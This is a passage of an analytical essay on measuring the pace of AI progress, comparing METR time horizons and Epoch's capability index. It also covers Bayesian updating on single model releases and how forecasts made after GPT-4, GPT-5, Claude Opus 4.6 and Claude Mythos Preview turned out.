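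To check that the curve was not just following noise, the researchers divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. On all 12 measures, both versions of their method had lower average errors than METR's approach with a common slope. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from GPT-4's era. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the study hardly affects comparisons among recent releases.

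Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also partly supports METR's chart. Their estimates of ability, α, match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly once both are on the same scale (R² = 0.996). The straight-line method had in effect estimated ability well but converted it into the wrong number of minutes in the flat range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that difficulty could rise faster or more slowly for tasks longer than the current ones, which go up to about 30 hours.

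### Can good predictions settle the scale?

One reply to Lewis is that a scale should be judged by how well it predicts results. Lewis notes that chess ratings once assumed that performances followed a bell curve, which predicted too few upsets, and that the logistic curve replaced it because it predicted results better. Nguyen and Fithian also chose their curve for how well it predicts.

But some scales make identical predictions. In the simplest item response formula, we can replace ability θ with φ = e^θ and difficulty b with δ = e^b:

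P(success) = σ(θ − b) = φ ÷ (φ + δ)

Models with θ of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have φ of about 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The gains in θ are equal, while each gain in φ is about 2.7 times the one before. No test result could favor one version over the other, because both give every model the same chance of answering each question correctly. A commenter on Lewis's essay writes that linear progress on one such scale is exactly the same as exponential progress on the other.

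The ECI and the time horizon are related in much the same way. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the ECI's earlier pace of 8 points a year implies that horizons would triple each year, and its later pace of 15 points implies eightfold growth. Both are close to what METR measured. A steady line on the ECI chart and a steep curve on the time horizon chart can therefore show the same progress.

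Predictions can still show which scale makes past progress simplest to describe and extend, though the data so far leave much uncertain. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* extends its growth curves to the date when horizons would reach 125 years. A straight line gives a date between mid-2031 and late 2033, and a quadratic gives one between mid-2028 and early 2032.

### Hours and money as units

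Another reply is that some units matter in themselves. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), Lizka argues that scores on mixed collections of questions cannot support claims about major jumps or slowdowns, but is more comfortable with time horizons, profits and measurements of how much AI speeds up people's work. An hour of human labor is the same unit whatever tasks a benchmark contains, and employers pay for labor by the hour.

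The unit is useful only to the extent that it relates to the work people want done. METR (2026) warned in January that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate. Even if a model needs help half as often, the remaining failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix. Horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate.

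Lewis considers money the least bad measure. The price customers will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, though not how much more able the model is. But economic measures often lag behind ability, and many other things affect them. They are also no safer to extrapolate. One commenter who likes revenue as a measure noted that if Anthropic's revenue continued on its trend, it would equal the rest of the world economy in about three years.

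### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims about pace hold on any scale that keeps models in the same order, and others depend on the units.

| Claim | Holds on every order-preserving scale? |
|---|---|
| This model is better than the last one | Yes |
| This release moved the frontier | Yes |
| GPT-4 earned an A years before Caplan expected an AI to | Yes |
| One developer is six months behind another | Yes |
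| This release was a bigger leap than the last | No |
| Progress is accelerating | No |
| Progress is twice as fast as it used to be | No |
| This model is twice as able as the last one | No |

Even the claims that hold need a sound ranking of models. Lizka describes two models. One solves about 40% of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 20% of its hardest, and the other solves 60% and 5%. Which is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems get. The method of fitting can also distort a ranking. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its results, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

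Even the claims that fail can sometimes be defended. Lewis accepts that people can sometimes rank gaps without a unit. For example, they can judge that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Similarly, a very large gain may exceed a very small one on every defensible scale, but this doesn't help much in comparing two gains of similar size.

Even if ability has no proper unit, developers can be compared by how long they take to move between the same two levels. If one takes six months and a competitor takes a year, the first is faster on any scale of ability. Open models can be compared in the same way with the closed models that reached the same scores earlier. But the frontier passes each level only once, so dates alone cannot show that it is accelerating.

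Claims about doubling times fall between the two groups. If ability were proportional to the square of the horizon, every doubling time would be half as long, but a fall from seven months to 3.6 would still be a fall of nearly half. Any other positive power would also preserve that proportion. But a constant doubling time counts as acceleration when progress is measured in hours and as steady progress when it is measured in doublings.

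## How far should one release move an estimate of the pace?

One new release should usually change an estimate of the pace only a little. Measurement error alone can make the rate between the last two releases appear several times the long-run rate, and a model that really is ahead of the trend is still one point among many. A release deserves more weight when it contradicts a view that such a result was almost impossible.

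### The rate between two releases

METR's time horizons make it easy to calculate a pace from any two models:

doubling time = days between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, with an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That is 1.08 doublings in 109 days, or one every 101 days, compared with a long-run doubling time of about seven months.

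METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was too wide to confirm this apparent sharp acceleration. It ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even if we treat GPT-5's horizon as exact, the lower end would make Opus 4.5 worse than GPT-5, and the upper end would mean a doubling every 34 days. METR doubted the upper end, which was so high because the test had too few long tasks. But one of the method's main developers wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that they had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Those two values give doubling times of 177 and 72 days.

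Later that month, METR published new estimates for both models using its enlarged task set, Time Horizon 1.1. The table also includes OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, to give two intervals to compare.

| Task set | o3 | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Doubling time, o3 to GPT-5 | Doubling time, GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0 | 94 minutes | 138 minutes | 289 minutes | 204 days | 102 days |
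| Time Horizon 1.1 | 121 minutes | 214 minutes | 320 minutes | 137 days | 188 days |

The pace seems to double after GPT-5 on the old tasks but to fall by about a quarter on the new ones, mainly because GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by only 11%. GPT-5 ends one interval and begins the next, so if its estimated horizon is too low, progress looks too slow before it and too fast after it. That single error can create an apparent acceleration. If we leave out GPT-5 and measure from o3 to Opus 4.5, the two sets of tasks give much closer doubling times of 137 and 158 days.

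Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the errors in their horizons partly cancel when two models are compared. On the new task set, METR's intervals were 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. If the errors were independent, the change between the two models could be anything from a loss of 0.9 doublings to a gain of 2.0. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, a figure chosen for illustration, the range would shrink to between a loss of 0.1 and a gain of 1.2, which still includes no progress at all.

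A longer gap between the models helps more. METR's record begins with GPT-2 in 2019, and according to the January note, it hardly matters whether that model's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. The average doubling time between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 is 5.4 months with the first value and 6.5 months with the second. By contrast, a sixfold error in GPT-5's horizon could change the doubling every 101 days to a decline or a doubling every 30 days.

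### The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. METR's corrected horizon is 4 hours 53 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6, which implies a doubling every 56 days. If we again treat the earlier model's horizon as exact, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, is consistent with anything from a doubling every 19 days to one every 20 months.

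Different ways of analyzing the same test runs also give very different horizons, as METR showed in March:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Standard method, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Standard method, private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

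Using the same slope for every model gave the best predictions on tasks left out of the fit. The adjustment for errors in human times is much less certain. It matters because, when those times are noisy, METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

If Opus 4.5's horizon is about the same on the private tasks as on the full set, the private-task estimate for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every 131 days. That equals METR's estimate of the trend since 2023, so the apparent acceleration disappears. Almost all of the difference between the private-task and full-set estimates comes from four public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its attempts at each, and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and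 METR considers the scores legitimate. A few tasks can therefore determine whether a release appears to break the trend, even when the scores are legitimate.

### One release in a longer record

A line fitted to all the releases gives the newest one less influence. Suppose that n releases come at equal intervals, and that the last is a distance d above the trend fitted to the others. Including it makes the line steeper by

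change in slope per interval = 6d ÷ (n(n + 1))

A release's influence on the slope is its distance from the middle of the record divided by the sum of all the releases' squared distances from the middle. For the last release, the distance is (n − 1) ÷ 2 and the sum is n(n² − 1) ÷ 12, so its influence is 6 ÷ (n(n + 1)). Doubling the number of releases cuts the last one's influence to roughly a quarter.

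Suppose that releases come every two months and the newest is four months ahead of the trend. If its predecessor was on the trend, the new model represents six months of progress in two, so the rate between the last two releases is three times the trend. The effect on the fitted line depends on the length of the record:

| Number of releases, including the newest | Rate between the last two | Rise in the fitted rate |
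|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 times the trend | 100% |
| 5 | 3 times the trend | 40% |
| 10 | 3 times the trend | 11% |
| 20 | 3 times the trend | 3% |

The 11% figure describes the average pace over the whole record. If the pace tripled just before the tenth release, a single straight line would greatly underestimate the current pace. A line with a break in it responds to such a change much faster, but its slope after the break may depend on only two or three models.

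Anthropic fitted lines of this kind to its AECI scores after it built Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The pace increased by a factor of 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 with the break one release later, at Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year through eight earlier models, which put it about five months ahead. If those nine models had come out three months apart, adding Mythos Preview would have made a single straight line through the scores only about 11% steeper.

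### Bayes' rule

A trend line shows how far a release is from the usual pattern, but not how likely it is that the pace has changed. Bayes' rule addresses that question by comparing how well different explanations predict the result:

odds of acceleration after the jump = odds before × P(jump if accelerating) ÷ P(jump if not)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, which is odds of 1 to 4. A jump as large as the latest one has a 40% chance if progress has accelerated and a 15% chance if it has not. Multiplying the odds by 40 ÷ 15 gives updated odds of 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%.

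The jump is weaker evidence if the person heard about it because it was the most striking of many results. What matters then is the chance that at least one result would look so impressive. If that chance is 80% with acceleration and 60% without it, the probability rises only from 20% to 25%. The starting probability matters as well:

| Probability before the jump | After a jump on a test chosen in advance | After the most striking of many results |
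|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 7% |
| 20% | 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 73% | 57% |

If acceleration means progress at twice the old rate, a 20% chance of acceleration makes the expected pace 1.2 times the old one. A jump on a test chosen in advance doubles that chance to 40%, but raises the expected pace by only 17%, to 1.4 times the old one. A jump that is the most striking of many results raises the chance to 25% and the expected pace by 4%, to 1.25 times the old one.

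A release without a jump is evidence too. In this example, such a release has a 60% chance if progress has accelerated and an 85% chance if it has not, so seeing one lowers the probability of an acceleration from 20% to 15%. The reduction is small because most releases show no jump in either case. Someone who raises their estimate after every jump but ignores ordinary releases will eventually become convinced of an acceleration, whether or not there is one.

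If a second jump were independent of the first, it would raise the probability from 40% to 64%. But consecutive releases are rarely independent, since they often share methods, data and computing equipment. A lasting gain in one model can also put the next one above the old trend without any further acceleration.

### Four explanations of Claude Mythos Preview

On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview showed about six months' worth of progress in two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considers four explanations: the result was a fluke or Anthropic was catching up; the training run was unusually large; the model had a general skill at long tasks; or AI helped speed up the research. Later releases should look different depending on which explanation is right.

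If the result was a fluke, later models should return to the old trend. A model released two months after Mythos Preview and exactly on that trend would score slightly lower than Mythos Preview. People might mistake this for a slowdown in the underlying pace.

If Anthropic was instead catching up, its progress would slow to the industry's pace once it reached the frontier. Some evidence for this came from outsiders who converted Mythos Preview's score to the public ECI scale and found it roughly on the industry's trend. Todd suspected that the two indexes used different benchmarks, but a reader replied that the conversion used Anthropic's own data and only allowed comparison with other developers' models. Mythos Preview could therefore be ahead of Anthropic's trend without being ahead of the industry's.

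The second explanation is that Anthropic increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Such an increase makes gains arrive earlier. Anthropic's next models might stay four months ahead of the old trend, or lose that lead if training compute then grew more slowly, but they should not keep pulling further ahead. Other developers should get similar jumps when they train much larger models.

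The third explanation is that models are learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that work on tasks of any length. A model that can finish a task that takes several weeks might then soon manage one that takes several months. Time horizons would grow faster and faster, while scores on short questions might stay on trend. One of Todd's readers doubted this, because getting good at tasks that take several weeks doesn't make a junior programmer as good as a senior one at planning a huge project.

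Horizons could also accelerate because of how people measure long tasks. Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, observes that many months-long software projects consist largely of tasks that take a few weeks. A model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on much longer projects by dividing them up. Its horizon in hours of human labor would rise sharply without the model becoming similarly better at each part. A colleague of Cotra's suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, since a team can also divide up the work. Cotra doubts that division would work fully, because breaking a six-month project into completely separate parts might take two months.

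The fourth explanation is that AI made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple the pace of progress. If so, later models should keep pulling ahead on many kinds of task, and independent measurements should find very large gains in productivity. Todd thought the gains were too small to explain a tripling. In February, the median Anthropic researcher estimated that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, and the average estimate for Mythos Preview in a later survey was four times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thought the true figure was nearer 1.6, which Todd estimates would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

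A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. If doubling the pace takes nine times as much research labor, then under the same assumptions tripling it takes 25 times as much, because methods would have to improve five times as fast. Mythos Preview also could not have contributed to most of its own development, so the gains from earlier models are more relevant here than the fourfold estimate.

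Todd found the first two explanations most plausible but did not rule out the others. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded in November that AI probably caused most of the later speedup at Anthropic.

Two more releases would do much to separate a fluke, a lasting but one-off gain, and a faster trend. In the earlier example, releases come every two months and the tenth is four months ahead:

| What happens after the tenth release | Lead of the 11th | Lead of the 12th | Rise in the rate fitted to all 12 |
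|---|---|---|---|
| Models return to the old trend | 0 months | 0 months | 5% |
| Progress continues at the old pace from the higher level | 4 months | 4 months | 19% |
| Progress continues at three times the old pace | 8 months | 12 months | 41% |

In the second case, the fitted rate rises by 19% although progress is no faster after the jump than before it. Comparing the new models with one another avoids this mistake. Even in the third case, we can't tell from the new models whether the cause is general skill or AI-assisted research. We would need to know which tasks improved, how much computing power the developer used and how much AI helped its researchers.

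Todd wanted to see METR's 80% time horizon for Mythos Preview. If the model represented six months of progress in two months, he expected an 80% horizon of about 6 hours and a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 80% horizon was the more useful test.

He also looked at revenue, which developers can't raise by training on test questions. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3–4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. If two companies start equal and grow steadily at 3.5 and 10 times a year, their combined revenue grows 6.75 times in the first year and 8.3 times in the second, though neither has accelerated.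 As with the benchmark scores, the useful evidence would be whether Anthropic's growth continued after it caught up.

### How long an acceleration takes to detect

Ho and colleagues tested how soon benchmark scores would reveal an acceleration. They simulated models whose ability suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising steadily. They then estimated the models' abilities from the simulated scores and fitted a line with one break, fitting the date of the break as well. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break was a large enough multiple of the slope before it.

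With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when every model sped up. A developer that releases a model every two months would add only one or two in that time, but the method can also use other developers' models. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Noise mattered far more. Increasing it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

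The short delay comes with many false alarms. When the simulated pace stayed constant, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If the chance of acceleration is again 20% beforehand, an alarm would raise it only to about 40% at the average false-alarm rate, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. The chance would be 64% at the lowest false-alarm rate and 32% at the highest. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to identify possible accelerations for further study, not to confirm them.

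The method can also miss a real change. On actual benchmark scores, it estimated that progress had become 1.95 times as fast after a break in April 2024, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, so this did not count as a detected acceleration. The simulations used a sudden change of pace, and a gradual one would probably take longer to detect.

### When one release is strong evidence

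One release can be strong evidence against a view if its result had almost no chance under that view. Suppose two views are equally plausible, and the result had a 30% chance under the first and a 1% chance under the second. After the result, the second view's probability falls from 50% to 3%. The possibility of a faulty test limits how far it can fall. If there was a 5% chance of getting the same result through error even if the second view was true, that view's probability falls only to about 14%.

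GPT-5 was evidence of this kind against very fast progress in 2025. Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonably strong arguments for such progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and the upper bound of METR's later confidence interval on the old tasks was 4 hours 41 minutes. But the upper bound on the enlarged task set was 8 hours, so the evidence was less decisive than it first seemed. Greenblatt also relied on the year's other releases, which included no very large jumps despite much more reinforcement learning and several bigger training runs. He concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

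A release can also make a forecast implausible before its date arrives. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A reader called this strong evidence against the fastest growth curve in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. That curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, so to match it, the 80% horizon would have had to double about every 45 days from GPT-5's release. GPT-5 was strong evidence against that curve, but much weaker evidence against a milder acceleration.

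Opus 4.6 had a similar effect on a forecast that was too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. After METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra raised the prediction to more than 100 hours. A year-end horizon of 15 hours would now require almost no progress for ten months, unless METR had greatly overestimated Opus 4.6's horizon.

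The revised forecast raised both the level and the rate. Cotra's original median of 24 hours implied a doubling about every 178 days from Opus 4.5's horizon of roughly 5 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February, the same pace leads to about 43 hours at the end of the year. Reaching 100 hours by then requires a doubling every 108 days, about 1.65 times as fast. Opus 4.6 supports the increase from 24 to 43 hours much better than the further increase to 100, because the first increase follows from the model's estimated level without any change in pace.

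Cotra had other reasons to expect a faster pace. Horizons already seemed to be growing faster than their long-run trend, and agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. Opus 4.6 had also solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours, though it solved only four reliably. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, and the revision would have been hard to justify from that figure alone.

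The same reasoning applies to evidence from many models. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic rules out the view that more research labor barely speeds up progress without more computing power for experiments. The argument depends on METR's finding that AI labor caused most of the speedup. Davidson points out that anyone who doubts this finding must explain the faster progress another way, perhaps by concluding that each unit of research effort now achieves more. METR also would not have been surprised if the true speedup were only 1.3 times, and a strict limit on the effect of labor might allow that much. Davidson still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later, because that view is compatible with an initial doubling.

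## How have conclusions drawn from single releases turned out?

Several well-known conclusions drawn from single releases turned out within about a year to have underestimated or overestimated progress. Caplan forecast slow progress after ChatGPT got a D on his exam, and he was proved wrong about two months later. Commentators later took the long wait for a model better than GPT-4, and then the launch of GPT-5, as signs that progress was stalling, but better models soon followed. After two strong Anthropic releases in early 2026, some forecasters raised their expectations, and they now appear to have raised them too far.

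### The wait after GPT-4

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus led by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in such scores, so the frontier was in effect flat for about a year. Todd recalls people saying in early 2024 that pretraining had hit a wall. According to Epoch AI, none of the 17 models that have led since GPT-4 stayed on top for 100 days, and their median time on top was about seven weeks.

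The pace then nearly doubled around April 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1, released that December, scored 16.5 points more than GPT-4. Over the 21 months between those two releases, the frontier gained an average of 9.3 points a year, slightly more than the 8 points a year Epoch AI found for the period before April 2024.

How long a model leads depends on how far ahead it starts and how fast its rivals improve. If rivals were gaining 8 points a year, a model that arrived 8 points ahead of them would lead for a year, and their steady progress would not move the frontier during that time. GPT-4 may well have arrived with such a lead. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, points out that when ChatGPT launched, its technology was nearly a year old and OpenAI already had a far more capable model. After GPT-4, competition pushed developers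 to release models almost as soon as they had trained them.

Talk of a plateau therefore described the frontier fairly in 2023 but predicted 2024 badly. A gap of more than 100 days would be more unusual now than it was then. But we can't use the ECI record to estimate how often a long gap becomes a lasting plateau, because a lead counts as completed only when a better model appears.

### GPT-5 and the reported slowdown

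OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. *New Scientist* reported that its modest gains suggested progress was slowing, *The New Yorker* asked whether AI might not get much better, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. When Obsolete asked the *New Scientist* writer, Alex Wilkins, which benchmarks showed a smaller leap than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, he named MMLU and HumanEval. On the MMLU exam, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

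GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's gains on either test, because only 14 points remained on MMLU, where GPT-4 had gained 42, and 33 on HumanEval, where GPT-4 had gained 67. Its HumanEval result does not suggest stagnation, since it eliminated four-fifths of GPT-4's remaining errors.

Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by using different benchmarks for each step, choosing ones that were widely cited at the time and that the earlier model did badly on. It found large gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. These results counter the claim that GPT-5 barely improved on GPT-4, but they can't show which step was larger. Tests that the older model did badly on leave plenty of room for a big gain, and Epoch AI acknowledges that comparisons across different benchmarks are subjective.

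METR's time horizons allow a more direct comparison, because they put all three models on one scale. Epoch AI gives the growth in the 50% horizon for each step, and dividing by the time between releases gives a pace:

| Step | Growth in horizon | Doublings | Time between releases | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36 times | 5.2 | 34 months | 6.6 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25 times | 4.6 | 29 months | 6.2 months |

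Obsolete read the smaller multiple as a sign of a relative slowdown, but noted that the second interval was shorter. Adjusted for interval length, the second step was slightly faster, though the difference is too small to mean much.

People also compared GPT-5 with models that were only a few months old. It scored 2.9 points more on the ECI than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. That is about 9 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for reasoning models overall. This was some evidence of a slowdown, but it was weak because the uncertainty in each score was larger than the gain.

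The next few releases show how long it took for the frontier to return to the trend:

| New record holder | Release date | ECI | Gain since GPT-5 | Gain expected at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
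| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 11.3 | 9.9 |

For three months, progress could have seemed to be slowing. After six months, the frontier was about one point behind the trend, and by April it was slightly ahead. This comparison makes the trend look a little more accurate than it should, because Epoch AI estimated the 14 points a year partly from these models. METR's time horizon estimate for the best model also rose, from about 3.6 hours with GPT-5 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February, or to about 7 hours if we use only METR's private tasks for Opus 4.6. Depending on which Opus 4.6 estimate we use, the time horizon doubled every three and a half to six months, which is faster than the long-run trend in either case.

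The belief in a slowdown reached policymakers long before this evidence did. Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, was struck by how many people in Washington already assumed GPT-5 had failed. Obsolete argues that this view affected policy, though the timing alone does not show that GPT-5 changed any particular decision.

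### GPT-5 and the fastest growth curves

Some forum readers concluded more narrowly that GPT-5's 80% time horizon refuted the fastest growth curve in *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in tdko's thread that this curve was a simplified version of the original model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's central trajectory.

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later confirmed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the chart contained an error. The 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model. GPT-5 was good evidence against the published curve, which had been drawn incorrectly, but almost no evidence against the forecast it was meant to show.

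That forecast now looks wrong anyway. The same trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and 80% horizons are always shorter than 50% horizons. Unless the new tasks are much harder for models than the old ones, the forecast was more than four times too high. The skeptics in the thread were right to doubt it, but this only became clear after another 15 months of releases.

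Another reader in the thread expected models to fall behind even the slower exponential trend before their horizons reached 8 to 16 hours. Models have since passed that range, and the latest doubling time is 3.6 months. After GPT-5, Greenblatt extrapolated from a doubling time of 170 days and calculated that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, though he said he was not very confident in extrapolating so far ahead. At the latest pace, the same growth would take about 2.6 years.

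### Claude Opus 4.6 and the forecasts for 2026

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026. METR published time horizons for both on 20 February. The horizon for Opus 4.6 was nearly triple that of Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.3 Codex did worse than GPT-5.2, so someone who followed only one of the companies would have seen either a large jump or a decline. A reader in tdko's thread attributed the contrast to noise. The two new models are almost level on the ECI, at 155.6 and 155.9.

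In early March, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the seven-week-old January forecast of 24 hours was much too conservative, and raised it to more than 100 hours. In an informal poll in late 2025, METR staff gave an average probability of 68% to a horizon above 16 hours and 29% to one above 32 hours, which implies a median of about 22 hours. Only 10 to 12 people answered each question.

| Forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | Hours | Compared with 27 hours in November |
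|---|---|---|
| METR staff, late 2025 | about 22 | 0.3 doublings too low |
| Long-run trend, as Cotra calculated it in January | just under 20 | 0.4 doublings too low |
| Cotra, January | 24 | 0.2 doublings too low |
| Cotra, March | more than 100 | at least 1.9 doublings too high |

So far, Cotra's January forecast is the most accurate of the four, and the March revision is the least accurate. A few weeks remain in the year, but at METR's latest doubling time, a 27-hour horizon in late November would grow to only about 35 hours by the end of December. Cotra also wrote in March that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, but a model with a 27-hour horizon fails almost half of them.

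The November trend may explain why the revision overshot. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours implies a horizon of about 5 hours nine months earlier, in February. That is close to 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest of METR's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6, and well below the headline figure of 12 hours. If the lower estimate is more accurate, Opus 4.6 gave little reason to change a forecast that had started from about 5 hours in November 2025.

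This calculation assumes that horizons on the old and new tasks are comparable, which may not be true. Cotra's forecast was for tasks like those in METR's suite at the time, and Cotra expected METR to struggle to make enough long tasks to test the forecast. Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on some extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler. But the revision was also meant to cover less precisely specified tasks, and the best available measurements do not support it.

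### What happened after Claude Mythos Preview

Todd's tests for Claude Mythos Preview are especially useful because he wrote them down before the results came in. In one of them, he expected the model's 80% time horizon to be about 6 hours if it represented six months of progress in two months. METR added an early version of the model to its chart on 8 May. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, about half of Todd's figure.

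The model could still have been well ahead of the trend. Todd put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about an hour, so an increase to three hours was 1.6 doublings in two months. At METR's trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, that would take almost seven months. Todd had derived the 6-hour target from the relationship between METR's horizons and Anthropic's index, the AECI. Reaching it from about one hour required more than six months of ordinary progress, so missing it did not settle the question he had designed it to answer.

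Forecasts of the 50% horizon ranged much more widely. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted a line to the overall benchmark scores and horizons of 14 reasoning models and predicted about 16 hours. Todd estimated about 40 hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump from Opus 4.6 into 2.9 doublings and arrived at 87 hours, which it called "completely insane".

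METR could not check the three forecasts directly, because its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But if the best public models reached only 27 hours in November, seven months later, 87 hours in April is hard to believe and even 40 looks doubtful. Donahue's much lower forecast is the most plausible. All three forecasts started from a capability score, but the 87-hour forecast also depended on the unusually large jump on Anthropic's index carrying over fully to METR's tasks.

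Todd also wanted to see whether the next one or two big releases would be above the ECI trend. The table compares three major releases with a line that starts at GPT-5's score and rises 14 points a year:

| Release | Date | ECI | Trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 159.9 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 158.3 | 161.3 | −3.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | 161.7 | −0.7 |

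None of them shows a clear break from the trend, since the uncertainty in each score is at least three points. (Epoch AI refits the index as new data arrive, and in another version Fable 5 scores higher than GPT-5.5 Pro.)

Claude Mythos 5, the direct successor to Mythos Preview, also seemed like an ordinary advance at first. In June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but considered the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. A small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic supported this view.

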